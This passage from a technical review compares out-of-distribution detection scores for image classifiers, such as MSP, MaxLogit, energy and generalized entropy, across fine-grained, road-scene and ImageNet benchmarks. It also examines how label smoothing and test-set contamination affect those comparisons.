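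The results on held-out classes may even be inflated, because the networks started from ImageNet weights and may already have learned some of these classes, as in Fort and colleagues' CIFAR tests.

### Scores based on logits gain on one test and lose on the other

Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues didn't test MaxLogit, but their version of ODIN comes very close to it. They left out ODIN's changes to the image and only divided the logits by a constant $T$ of 1,000 before the softmax. When $T$ is much larger than the logits, $e^{z/T}$ is almost exactly $1 + z/T$, and the highest probability becomes

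$$\frac{e^{z_{\max}/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} \approx \frac{1}{C}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar{z}}{T}\right)$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average of the image's $C$ logits. The score therefore ranks images by how far the largest logit is above the average one. Since the average is usually near zero, the ranking should be nearly the same as MaxLogit's.

| Known classes | ODIN minus MSP, unrelated images | ODIN minus MSP, held-out classes | Energy minus MSP, unrelated images | Energy minus MSP, held-out classes |
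|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | +1.7 | −0.9 | +1.8 | −1.3 |
| Cars | +1.8 | −1.7 | +2.0 | −2.8 |
| Butterflies | +0.9 | −2.3 | +0.8 | −2.9 |
| Birds | +1.7 | −1.1 | +1.7 | −2.1 |

These differences are in AUROC points. On all four datasets, both logit scores beat MSP on unrelated images and lost to it on held-out classes. The gain on unrelated images is small, but it is what Hendrycks and colleagues' argument predicts for classifiers with many look-alike classes. The loss on held-out classes is a problem for anyone choosing MaxLogit because the classes are fine-grained. A bird classifier in the field is more likely to be given an image of an unknown bird than of a car, and MSP detected unknown birds better than either logit score.

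### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

When held-out classes are chosen at random, some species are easy to recognize as new and others are nearly identical to a known one. To separate these cases, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) introduced the Semantic Shift Benchmark in *Open-Set Recognition*. It sorts unknown classes by how much they resemble the known ones, and covers birds, cars, aircraft and ImageNet.

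For the birds, they used a dataset whose images carry labels for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each species, record how often each attribute appears in its images. This gives a list of 312 numbers, which they scale to unit length.
2. Compare two species by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The sum is 1 for identical lists and 0 for species that share no attributes.
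3. Rank each unknown species by its similarity to the closest known one, and divide the ranking into easy, medium and hard classes.

For aircraft, Vaze and colleagues used the family tree of models. An easy class comes from a manufacturer that isn't among the known classes, while a hard one is another variant in a known family. For example, the Airbus A330-300 is a hard class when the A330-200 is known. A hard car class can differ from a known one only in its model year. They say the car splits are the least reliable, because two cars with similar names don't always look alike. For ImageNet, they measured how far apart classes are in its hierarchy. Some images in the ImageNet splits contain known objects, which a later section discusses.

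The table shows MaxLogit's results with a ResNet-50. "Hard" includes the medium classes.

| Dataset | Known classes | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC, easy | AUROC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 100 | 86.2% | 88.3% | 79.3% |
| Cars | 98 | 97.1% | 94.0% | 82.2% |
| Aircraft | 50 | 91.7% | 90.7% | 82.3% |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 78.8% | 78.7% | 72.8% |

AUROC is 6 to 12 points lower on the hard classes. On ImageNet, Vaze and colleagues also increased the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000, and AUROC fell by only about 0.6 points. The difficulty of the task depends much more on how similar the unknown classes are to the known ones than on how many there are. For the birds, cars and aircraft, the networks started from weights trained without labels on photographs of scenes, so these results don't have the pretraining problem of the previous experiment.

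Vaze and colleagues published no MSP results on this benchmark, so we can't use it to tell which of the two detectors is better on hard classes. They compared the two on six older tests, training a small network on some of a dataset's classes and using other classes as unknown.

| Test | Known classes | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 6 | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| House numbers | 6 | 96.0% | 97.1% |
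| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 90.1% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, with 10 CIFAR-100 classes as unknown | 4 | 95.6% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10, with 50 CIFAR-100 classes as unknown | 4 | 94.0% | 96.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 82.7% | 83.0% |

MaxLogit scored higher in every comparison, including those on held-out classes of the same dataset. The similarity of known classes probably doesn't explain this, because the largest gain, 3.5 points, came with six CIFAR-10 classes, and the smallest, 0.3 points, came with the 20 classes from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

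Vaze and colleagues explain MaxLogit's advantage differently, by the size of the network's internal features. They measured the length of each image's feature vector while training a CIFAR-10 classifier. The lengths were about the same for known and unknown classes at first, but then grew much more for the known ones. Longer feature vectors produce larger logits, and the softmax removes much of the information about logit size. MaxLogit therefore has an advantage even when no two classes look alike.

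### Better classifiers detect new classes better

Vaze and colleagues' main claim is that classifiers that are more accurate on known classes also tend to be better at detecting unknown ones. Across five of the older tests, with MSP and two versions of a more elaborate method, the correlation between accuracy on known classes and AUROC on unknown ones was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. For a range of networks trained on ImageNet-1K, it was 0.88 on the hard classes and 0.63 on the easy ones. Among ResNets of different sizes, it was at least 0.99 on both.

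The 0.95 correlation is less impressive than it looks because it pools different datasets. Digits are easy to classify and new digits are easy to detect, while both tasks are hard on TinyImageNet. These differences would produce a high correlation even if improving a classifier on one dataset did not improve detection.

The experiments within a single dataset are better evidence. On TinyImageNet, Vaze and colleagues improved the training of the same small network with more passes through the data, stronger random changes to the images and a better learning-rate schedule. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 84.2%, and AUROC from 68.9% to 83.0%. Replacing MSP with MaxLogit accounted for only a small part of the AUROC gain, adding 0.7 points with the simplest training and 0.3 with the best.

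The published MSP result on TinyImageNet was 57.7%, from a network trained for only 30 passes through the data. With better training, MSP reached 82.7%. Several complicated methods had looked far better than MSP mainly because researchers compared them with a poorly trained classifier.

Accuracy still isn't enough to predict detection. On the Semantic Shift Benchmark, the car classifier is 5 points more accurate than the aircraft classifier, but their AUROCs on hard classes are almost equal. A network can classify its 98 car models almost perfectly and still mistake last year's version of one for the version it was trained on. Better training may also improve accuracy and detection separately, in which case raising accuracy by another method needn't improve detection. Among Krumpl and colleagues' 56 ImageNet networks, detection stopped improving above the standard accuracy, which also suggests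 that higher accuracy doesn't always bring better detection.

### Making confidence fall gradually

Outlier Exposure trains a classifier to be uncertain about unrelated images. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues tried it with photographs collected from the web, after removing about 491,000 related to aircraft, cars, butterflies or birds. On the bird classifier, it raised the share of unrelated images caught by 29 percentage points, but the share of held-out birds caught fell by 1 point.

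To see why, they plotted the network's features in two dimensions. The web photographs surrounded the unrelated test images, which lay in a fairly compact region. The held-out birds were spread over a much wider area, and many were in or near a cluster of known birds. The network had not been trained on any images that would make it less confident there.

Mixture Outlier Exposure fills this gap with artificial images that are partly familiar:

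1. Take a training image $x_{\text{in}}$, such as a known bird, and a web photograph $x_{\text{out}}$.
2. Draw a random number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and blend the two images pixel by pixel:
$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_{\text{in}} + (1 - \lambda)x_{\text{out}}$$
A second version pastes a rectangle from one image into the other instead.
3. Blend the labels in the same proportion. The known bird has a probability of 1 for its species, and the web photograph has $1/C$ for each of the $C$ classes.
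4. Train the network for ten more passes on the original images and the blended ones.

The target for the top probability is then

$$\lambda + \frac{1 - \lambda}{C}$$

which falls in a straight line as the bird disappears from the picture. With 200 species, it is 1 for a complete bird, about 0.50 for an equal blend and 0.005 for the web photograph alone. After training, the detector is ordinary MSP.

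Mixing known images only with each other helped less. A blend of two known birds always has a target of at least 0.50 for one of them, so the network is never trained to give very low confidence. Cut-and-paste blending with web photographs caught 4 to 13 points more of the held-out images than MSP with standard training, and raised AUROC by 2.0 to 2.6 points. It also improved classification by about 1 point on average. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that blends close to a real bird served as extra training data.

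### Results from 2025 and 2026

Progress on held-out classes has been slow. *Dual Feature Decoupling for Fine-Grained OOD Detection* (Li, Huang and Guan, 2026) used the same four datasets to test a network that suppresses style and background, such as lighting or the branches behind a bird. The table gives the share of held-out images caught. ViM, a detector from 2022, combines the logits with the part of an image's features that is usually small for familiar images.

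| Method | Aircraft | Cars | Butterflies | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 21.4% | 56.1% | 32.8% | 22.4% |
| ViM | 7.3% | 17.4% | 22.6% | 8.9% |
| Mixture Outlier Exposure, cut-and-paste | 29.4% | 68.9% | 40.2% | 26.7% |
| Same, with the network of Li, Huang and Guan | 30.6% | 70.3% | 41.5% | 30.8% |

Even the last method misses more than two thirds of the unknown birds. Its AUROC on them is 81.4%, compared with 77.1% for MSP. Testing a detector on unrelated images can be very misleading. ViM detected all of the unrelated images given to the aircraft classifier but only one in fourteen of the unknown aircraft.

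In *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025) report a seemingly much better AUROC of 99.8% on birds for a method that blends the logits of the two images as well as the pixels. But they also report 99.3% for the original Mixture Outlier Exposure, which scored about 80% on held-out birds in the other two papers.

The test images probably differ. The accuracies that Shinohara and colleagues list for birds, aircraft and butterflies fit test sets of 800, 576 and 768 images, which are the sizes of Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues' validation sets rounded down to full batches of 32. The OOD images in that validation data were web photographs. If Shinohara and colleagues used those photographs too, their figures measure the easy task of rejecting unrelated images, although their paper describes the OOD images as held-out classes.

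### When unrelated images are hard as well

Unrelated images aren't always easy to detect. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers whose training images all come from one visual setting, such as microscope slides of tissue or satellite photographs. On some of their eight datasets, standard detectors wrongly accepted more than half of the OOD images, even when these looked completely different from the training images.

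Their explanation starts from what such a classifier has to learn. Every training image is a satellite photograph, so the features that distinguish satellite photographs from other pictures say nothing about the class. Training gives the network no reason to keep them. The features of an image, $h$, then have a large part $h_{\parallel}$ that separates the classes and a small remainder $h_{\perp}$ that might reveal an unusual picture. The last layer multiplies the features by a table of weights $W$ and adds a constant $b$ for each class. Since it learned to separate classes, it nearly ignores the remainder:

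$$z = W(h_{\parallel} + h_{\perp}) + b \approx W h_{\parallel} + b$$

If an unrelated image resembles a known class in $h_{\parallel}$, its logits resemble those of that class. Yang and colleagues derive this for MSP and the energy score, but it also holds for MaxLogit and any other score that uses only the logits.

Having few classes makes this worse. On six of the eight datasets, the features varied in about as many independent directions as there were classes. That may be why the classifier for 200 birds did so much better on unrelated images, though its ImageNet pretraining may also have helped.

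Detecting images from an unfamiliar setting requires different information from detecting new classes in a familiar one. Yang and colleagues showed this with DINOv2, a network trained without labels on many kinds of image. Its features gave an FPR95 of 1.09% on images from other settings and 81.21% on held-out classes from the same setting. They then used DINOv2 to guide the training of ordinary classifiers, which reduced the FPR95 of three feature-based detectors by 11 to 13 percentage points on images from other settings.

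### Road scenes, pixel by pixel

A self-driving car has to locate unfamiliar objects, so its classifier labels every pixel, for example as road, building or vehicle. This task, called semantic segmentation, typically involves only a dozen or so classes in these tests. The detector scores each pixel by its MSP or largest logit, and AUROC measures how well those scores separate pixels of unfamiliar objects from familiar ones. Because the comparison is made pixel by pixel, a truck that fills half the picture affects the result much more than a small animal far down the road.

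Hendrycks and colleagues included two road-scene tests in their study of large-scale detection. StreetHazards consists of computer-generated street scenes with out-of-place objects. BDD-Anomaly uses real driving photographs and leaves some kinds of object, such as motorcycles and trains, out of the training images.

| Test | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|
| StreetHazards | 87.7% | 89.3% |
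| BDD-Anomaly | 87.7% | 92.6% |

On BDD-Anomaly, MaxLogit reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 12.3% to 7.4%, or by about 40%. On StreetHazards, it reduced the share by only 13%.

Similar classes can't explain these gains, since a road and a building look nothing alike. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the borders between objects. A pixel on the edge of a building may belong to the building or to the sky behind it, so the network divides the probability between them, and MSP drops sharply along the outline of almost everything in the picture. The largest logit can stay high there, because the logit for "sky" may already be high before the one for "building" has fallen.

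Suppose there are 12 classes, and all the logits not listed in the table are 0.

| Pixel | Logits | MSP | Largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a building | 10 for building | 0.9995 | 10 |
| Edge of the building | 9 for building, 9 for sky | 0.50 | 9 |
| Unfamiliar object | 5 for vehicle | 0.93 | 5 |

MSP gives the edge of the building a higher anomaly score than the unfamiliar object, while MaxLogit ranks them correctly. This works only if both logits stay high at the edge. If both fell to 4 there, MaxLogit would raise a false alarm too. In the example pictures from Hendrycks and colleagues, both detectors give false alarms along borders, though MaxLogit gives fewer. They didn't measure how much of the gain in AUROC comes from borders, which would take a separate test without the border pixels.

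### Ambiguous images and look-alikes

The word "similar" tends to obscure two different difficulties in the bird and road experiments. The first is ambiguous in-distribution images, where the classifier can't decide between known classes and the detector may raise a false alarm. Examples are the edge of a building and a photograph of a gull that could be either of two known species. The second is look-alikes, which are OOD images that closely resemble a known class. The detector may accept an unknown gull, for instance, because the classifier takes it for a familiar one.

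MaxLogit can help with ambiguous images, as it did with the terriers in the ImageNet-1K example. It helps mainly when the OOD images are unlike any known class and get small logits. On unrelated images, the two logit scores improved on MSP with all four fine-grained datasets.

MSP and MaxLogit both miss an unknown gull that closely resembles one known species. If the gull falls between two known species, MSP may flag it while MaxLogit accepts it, as with the unknown dog breed and the teapot. Any score that accepts known gulls even when their species is hard to identify will tend to accept this unknown gull too. This may be why the logit scores did worse than MSP on held-out classes.

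The same can happen on the road, where a network that misclassifies a train as a bus gives it a large "bus" logit. If a look-alike has the same logits as an object from a known class, no formula applied to those logits can separate the two. The network would have to learn features that distinguish them, but ordinary training only teaches it to distinguish the training classes from each other.

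## Later scores and what they reveal about the softmax

Since Basart's thesis, researchers have proposed several scores based on raw logits and several based on softmax probabilities, and some of the best use only the probabilities. The thesis attributed MSP's weakness to the softmax, which discards information that the logits contain. If that were the whole problem, the logit-based scores should beat every probability-based score.

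### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that combines all the logits:

$$E(x) = \ln \sum_{j} e^{z_j}$$

As with MSP, a low value marks the image as OOD. Their own definition of energy has a minus sign in front, but the detector is the same. The relation between MSP and the largest logit from the ImageNet-1K example then becomes

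$$\ln \text{MSP} = z_{\max} - E(x)$$

Liu, Owens and colleagues use this equation to argue against MSP. Familiar images tend to have both a higher largest logit and a higher energy score, so subtracting one from the other cancels part of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images that a detector could use.

Two images from a classifier with three classes show how the scores differ.

| Image | Logits | MSP | Largest logit | Energy score |
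|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 0 | 0.50 | 6 | 6.69 |
| B | 6.5, 0, 0 | 0.997 | 6.5 | 6.50 |

MSP and MaxLogit score B as more familiar than A, while the energy score does the reverse. A high second-largest logit lowers an image's MSP, raises its energy score, and leaves its MaxLogit unchanged. The energy score is never below the largest logit and exceeds it by at most $\ln C$, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand.

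On CIFAR-10, the energy score reduced the share of OOD images wrongly accepted from 51.0% to 33.0%, averaged over six test sets, at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. Average AUROC rose by only 1 point, to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on textures and house numbers. On CIFAR-100, the share of images wrongly accepted fell less, from 80.4% to 73.6%, but average AUROC rose more, from 75.5% to 79.6%.

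Liu, Owens and colleagues illustrate the problem with a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image of a house number. The photograph has an MSP of 1.0 and an energy score of 11.19, while the house number has an MSP of 0.99 and an energy score of 7.11. The gap is much easier to see in the energy scores, but MSP also ranks this pair correctly, and AUROC depends only on the ranking.

They also argue that the energy score follows the probability density of the training data, so that rarer kinds of image score lower. This holds if the classifier is treated as a model of that density, but ordinary training doesn't make it one. Adding a constant to all of an image's logits changes its energy score, as it does with MaxLogit, but leaves the training loss the same. Their second method trains the energy score directly by penalizing familiar images that score below one limit and unrelated outlier images that score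 above another. This reduced the error rate on CIFAR-10 to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for Outlier Exposure, which also trains on outliers.

On ImageNet-1K, the energy score's advantage over MSP depends on the OOD images. *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic, 2024) lists results for a ResNet-50. On plants, textures and varied photographs, the energy score had an average AUROC of 89.5%, compared with 85.2% for MSP. On two sets of classes similar to the known ones, the two were nearly tied, at 75.9% for the energy score and 76.0% for MSP.

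### How temperature changes the ranking

The constant $T$ by which ODIN divides the logits before the softmax is called the temperature. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the top class's term gives

$$S_T(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq \text{top}} e^{-(z_{\max} - z_j)/T}}$$

The score depends only on how far each other class's logit is below the top one. At a low temperature, the closest class contributes almost all of the sum over the other classes, because the exponential shrinks quickly as the gap grows. At a high temperature, all the other classes have a similar influence, which is why ODIN came close to MaxLogit in the bird and aircraft experiments.

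Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives a familiar dog a logit of 8 for each of two breeds and 0 for each of the other eight classes. An unfamiliar object gets a logit of 5 for one class and 0 for each of the other nine.

| Temperature | Score of the dog | Score of the object |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary MSP) | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.10064 | 0.10045 |

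The order of the two scores reverses at a temperature somewhere between 2 and 5. At a temperature of 1,000, both scores are close to the minimum of 0.1, but the small difference between them is enough to rank them.

A small change in temperature can remove MSP's disadvantage. In *GEN*, Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023) varied the temperature for classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K. MSP's AUROC was 81.9% at a temperature of 0.5, 87.6% at 1 and 88.5% at 2, which halves the logits before the softmax. MaxLogit, which temperature doesn't affect, scored 88.4%. They describe these figures as averages over six networks, but the ones at a temperature of 1 match their results for the Swin transformer, so the figures appear to cover that network alone.

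Raising the temperature has the opposite effect on the energy score. At a high temperature, the score's ranking approaches that of the average logit, which is nearly the same for every image. In the same experiment, its AUROC fell from 87.8% to 62.3% when the temperature rose from 1 to 2. Liu, Owens and colleagues also found that a higher temperature made the energy score worse, and they recommended a temperature of 1.

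### Generalized entropy

The main proposal in *GEN* is a score that uses only softmax probabilities, but more of them than the largest. It sorts them from highest to lowest, writes $p_{(m)}$ for the one in place $m$, and computes

$$G(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{(m)}^{\gamma}\,\bigl(1 - p_{(m)}\bigr)^{\gamma}$$

A high value marks the image as OOD. Liu, Lochman and Zach set $\gamma$ to 0.1 and $M$ to 100, so for ImageNet-1K the sum leaves out the 900 least likely classes. Including them made detection worse for most networks.

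The small exponent lets tiny probabilities add substantially to the score. A probability of 0.00000001 raised to the power 0.1 is 0.16, and 0.001 raised to the same power is 0.50. Suppose a terrier gets 0.5 for each of two breeds and about 0.00000001 for each of the next 98 classes. An unfamiliar object gets 0.9 for one class, and the remaining 0.1 is spread evenly over 99 others. Generalized entropy is about 17 for the terrier and 50 for the object, so it correctly ranks the terrier as more familiar. MSP ranks the object as more familiar because its highest probability is 0.9, compared with 0.5 for the terrier.

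Liu, Lochman and Zach compared the scores on four OOD sets: plants, textures, a varied collection of photographs, and images selected because they fool ImageNet classifiers. They also included Shannon entropy, $-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$, an older measure of how spread out the probabilities are. The table gives the average AUROC for each network.

| Network | MSP | MaxLogit | Shannon entropy | Generalized entropy |
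|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 77.0% | 78.4% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| DeiT | 79.4% | 76.8% | 80.6% | 84.6% |
| RepVGG | 78.0% | 77.5% | 79.0% | 81.3% |
| ResNet-50-D | 78.0% | 75.5% | 78.8% | 82.8% |
| Swin | 87.6% | 88.4% | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| ViT | 89.3% | 94.6% | 91.9% | 94.3% |
| Mean | 81.6% | 81.9% | 83.1% | 85.7% |

MaxLogit beat MSP on only three of the six networks, and its slightly higher average is due to the ViT. Generalized entropy and Shannon entropy, which has no settings to tune, both beat MSP on all six networks and MaxLogit on five.

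Generalized entropy gained less on new data. Liu, Lochman and Zach tested it with the same settings on two sets of scenes they had not used before. It averaged 83.9%, compared with 83.1% for MSP and 80.7% for MaxLogit. Its lead over MSP was 0.8 points, down from 4 points in the main test. The method may suit scenes less well, or the settings may fit the first four sets better than others.

### What the softmax actually discards

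These results suggest that the fault lies in keeping only the largest probability. A short calculation supports this. Each log probability is the class's logit minus the energy score, $\ln p_j = z_j - E(x)$. Subtracting the average log probability from the largest one removes the energy score and leaves

$$\ln p_{\max} - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j} \ln p_j = z_{\max} - \bar{z}$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average of the image's logits. The probabilities therefore reveal the top class's lead over the average class exactly. The only thing they can't reveal is the average itself.

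The softmax discards little information in ordinary classifiers, because training keeps the average logit close to zero. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) measured an average logit of about 0.003 for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.001 between images. For a network like this, the softmax probabilities are enough to reproduce MaxLogit's ranking almost perfectly, provided that the computer stores the small ones precisely enough.

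Basart's explanation is therefore too broad. The information that makes MaxLogit better than MSP is still present after the softmax, and MSP loses it in the next step by using only the largest probability. Earlier results from KL matching and Huang and Li's group softmax, which also work with probabilities, had already suggested this.

### Direction and length

MaxLogit has also turned out to combine two quantities of very different value. Leaving aside the constant that the last layer adds for each class, a logit is the product of the image's features $h$ and the class's weights $w_i$:

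$$z_i = w_i \cdot h = \|w_i\|\,\|h\|\cos\theta_i$$

The cosine measures how closely the features point in the direction of class $i$, and $\|h\|$ is the length of the feature vector. After training, the weights of all classes have about the same length, so the largest logit is roughly the largest cosine times the feature length. Zhang and Xiang (2023), in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested the two parts separately on CIFAR-100. They used a wide residual network trained with each of three losses and averaged the AUROC over six OOD sets.

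| Training loss | MSP | MaxLogit | Cosine alone | Length alone | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% | 81.0% | 81.8% | 56.9% | 82.3% |
| Center loss | 74.9% | 79.0% | 79.0% | 64.9% | 80.3% |
| Focal loss | 82.1% | 80.2% | 81.5% | 43.9% | 83.1% |

Center loss pulls the features of each class toward their average, and focal loss gives less weight to training images that the network already classifies confidently. With the standard loss, the cosine alone slightly outperformed MaxLogit, while the length was only a little better than guessing. Multiplying the two gives the length too much influence. The "decoupled" version adds them instead, with a weight for the cosine that Zhang and Xiang tuned on random noise.

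This complicates Vaze and colleagues' explanation that MaxLogit benefits from the length of the features. Zhang and Xiang also found that OOD images have shorter features on average, but on CIFAR-100 the lengths overlap too much to be useful alone. Most of MaxLogit's advantage over MSP there must come from their direction, because the cosine ignores length and still beat MSP by almost 6 points.

The result depends on the dataset and on training. On ImageNet-1K, length alone appears to have reached an AUROC above 80%, and the weighted sum scored only slightly higher than MaxLogit (87.3% against 86.6%). When Zhang and Xiang trained a CIFAR-100 model with center loss and a last layer that compared only directions, length alone scored 89.9% and the cosine 77.4%.

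### Using more of the top logits

If the runners-up contain useful information, a detector could also use them directly. Liang, Hou and colleagues did this with LogitGap, which subtracts the average of the next few logits from the largest:

$$S_{\text{gap}}(x) = z_{(1)} - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{m=2}^{N} z_{(m)}$$

Here $z_{(m)}$ is the logit ranked $m$th. $N$ was chosen using at most 100 familiar images and artificial OOD examples, made by blending the features of familiar images and adding noise. The score leaves out the lowest logits because they are similar for familiar and unfamiliar images and mostly add noise.

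When $N$ equals the number of classes $C$, LogitGap ranks images the same way as MSP at a very high temperature, because both scores then depend on how far the top logit is above the average logit. This limits the value of a theorem in the LogitGap paper, which guarantees that this version of LogitGap is at least as good as a softmax score if the temperature is above $2(C-1)$. For 1,000 classes, the temperature must be above 1,998, where the two scores already rank images almost identically. The theorem does not cover MSP at its usual temperature of 1.

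Shijo and colleagues found that networks differ in which logits are useful and in how a detector should use them. Their ImageNet-1K table shows the share of OOD images wrongly accepted, averaged over six OOD sets.

| Network | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 77.8% | 80.3% | 86.1% |
| MobileNetV3 | 75.0% | 66.4% | 64.3% |
| Swin | 54.2% | 47.9% | 48.7% |

Each score is the best one for one of the networks. High runners-up seem to be a warning sign on ResNet-50d, where MSP won, and a sign of familiarity on MobileNetV3, where the energy score won. Their own method finds out which applies:

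1. Make artificial OOD examples by blending pairs of training images from different classes, and by drawing random features far from those of the training data.
2. For each place in the sorted list of logits, measure how well that logit separates the training images from the artificial examples.
3. Keep the best 10% of places, which is 100 for ImageNet-1K. Give a place a plus sign if its logit is higher for training images and a minus sign if it is lower.
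4. Rescale the logits so that each place has the same average and spread, and add the signed average of the selected ones to the largest logit.

The method had an average AUROC of 86.9% over six networks, compared with 81.9% for MaxLogit, 82.1% for MSP and 85.3% for generalized entropy. On the networks the researchers examined most closely, the second-highest logit contributed little, and many of the useful logits ranked further down. Using the logits ranked 10 to 80 for every network gave almost the same average AUROC, 86.8%. But the researchers picked that range after looking at results on real OOD images, so it may do worse on new OOD images.

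The differences between networks may come from their training. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports that various detectors performed about equally after training with a modified loss. If so, a comparison of MSP and MaxLogit on one network partly reflects how that network was trained.

### Label smoothing

One common ingredient of such recipes is label smoothing, which replaces the usual training target of 1 for the right class and 0 for the rest. With a smoothing strength $\alpha$, the targets are

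$$1 - \alpha + \frac{\alpha}{C} \;\text{ for the right class,} \qquad \frac{\alpha}{C} \;\text{ for every other class}$$

For 1,000 classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the target probabilities are 0.9001 for the right class and 0.0001 for each of the others. In ordinary training, a larger lead for the right class always lowers the loss, so its logit can keep growing. With label smoothing, the ideal lead is $\ln(0.9001/0.0001)$, or about 9.1. If the average logit is zero, the ideal largest logit is also about 9.1 for every training image, easy or difficult.

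Xia and colleagues studied how this affects selective classification, in which a system rejects its least confident predictions to avoid mistakes. Label smoothing adds a term to the gradient of the loss for class $i$:

$$\alpha\left(t_i - \frac{1}{C}\right)$$

where $t_i$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. When the top class is right, this term pushes the largest logit down with a strength of almost $\alpha$. When the top class is wrong, it pushes the largest logit up very slightly. The largest logit therefore shrinks mainly on images that the network gets right. *MaxSup* (2025) makes a related point about mistakes, where label smoothing lowers the right class's logit and so widens the gap to the wrong one.

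To check the effect, Xia and colleagues trained the same networks, varying only the strength of smoothing. They ranked predictions by MSP on a mixture of ImageNet photographs and sketches of the same classes. Among the most confident 10% of a ResNet-50's predictions, 1.8% were wrong without smoothing, 5.2% with a strength of 0.1, and 10.0% with 0.3. The sketches accounted for most of the additional errors. Smoothing improved overall accuracy, so a team that looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem.

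Among predictions with the same MSP, right and wrong ones had similar largest logits in networks trained without smoothing, but the wrong ones had larger logits in networks trained with it. If unfamiliar images behave like mistakes, the largest logit would be misleading on smoothed networks, and MaxLogit could perform worse than MSP. Dividing the logits by a measure of their overall size lowers the score when the largest logit is high for a given MSP. This largely repaired selective classification on the smoothed networks and made little difference on the others.

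Xia and colleagues left OOD detection for future work, so they didn't test whether unfamiliar images behave like misclassified ones. Lee and Cheon (2020), in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, tested how label smoothing affects OOD detection on house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Smoothing reduced AUROC at every strength they tried, and stronger smoothing reduced it more. They don't name their detector, but it was probably MSP because they followed the code for Outlier Exposure. Their results therefore show that smoothing harms OOD detection, but not whether it harms MaxLogit more than MSP.

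Ready-made networks give mixed evidence on that point. Xia and colleagues list DeiT, Swin and EfficientNetV2 among the networks whose published training code uses label smoothing. In the *GEN* experiments, MSP beat MaxLogit by 2.7 points on DeiT but lost by 0.8 on Swin. In Shijo and colleagues' tests on EfficientNetV2, MSP had the higher AUROC (81.9% compared with 79.1%) but wrongly accepted slightly more OOD images. These networks differ in many ways besides label smoothing, so the results are only suggestive.

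Zhang and Xiang's focal loss results show that a change in training can reverse MaxLogit's advantage over MSP. Using the same type of network and the same images, MaxLogit was 4.8 points ahead of MSP with the standard loss and 1.9 points behind with focal loss. Switching to focal loss improved MSP by 5.9 points and hardly changed MaxLogit.

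## Repeating the comparison on cleaner test sets

The choice of test images can change the result of a comparison as much as the choice of network. An OOD test counts every accepted image as a mistake, which is fair only if none of the images show a class that the classifier knows. In 2023, Bitterwolf and colleagues checked the usual ImageNet-1K test sets and found that they often contain images of known classes. They and other researchers then built cleaner test sets and repeated the comparison between MSP and newer detectors.

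### Known objects in the test sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues looked through 400 random images from each test set for objects from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, including objects in the background.

| Test set | Images with a known object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy ImageNet classes | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard ImageNet classes | 41.6% |
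| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Huang and Li selected the Places and iNaturalist sets for their 2021 experiment. OpenImage-O contains varied photographs that human labelers judged to be OOD, and ImageNet-O contains ImageNet-21K images that a ResNet-50 misclassifies with high confidence. With samples of 400 images, the true share could differ from the table by about 5 percentage points for Places and 1.5 for iNaturalist.

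Some categories overlap with ImageNet classes by definition, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet-1K. Known objects also turn up by chance in categories that don't overlap. A photograph of a table knife may include a plate, and images of the "striped" texture often show zebras. Choosing categories by name doesn't prevent this. Other researchers had already removed four textures that match ImageNet classes, such as "honeycombed", but 20.0% of the remaining images still showed a known object.

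### How contamination penalizes better classifiers

One test photograph shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A ViT recognizes the pole, which is an ImageNet class, and gives it a high probability, so the test counts this as a failure to detect an OOD image. A ResNet-50 does not recognize the pole, so its MSP is low and the test counts the image as correctly rejected. Another photograph shows a flying fox, a bat with no class of its own in ImageNet-1K, in front of some oranges. The ViT recognizes the oranges, while the ResNet-50 mistakes the scene for a squirrel monkey with such low confidence that the test counts its answer as a success.

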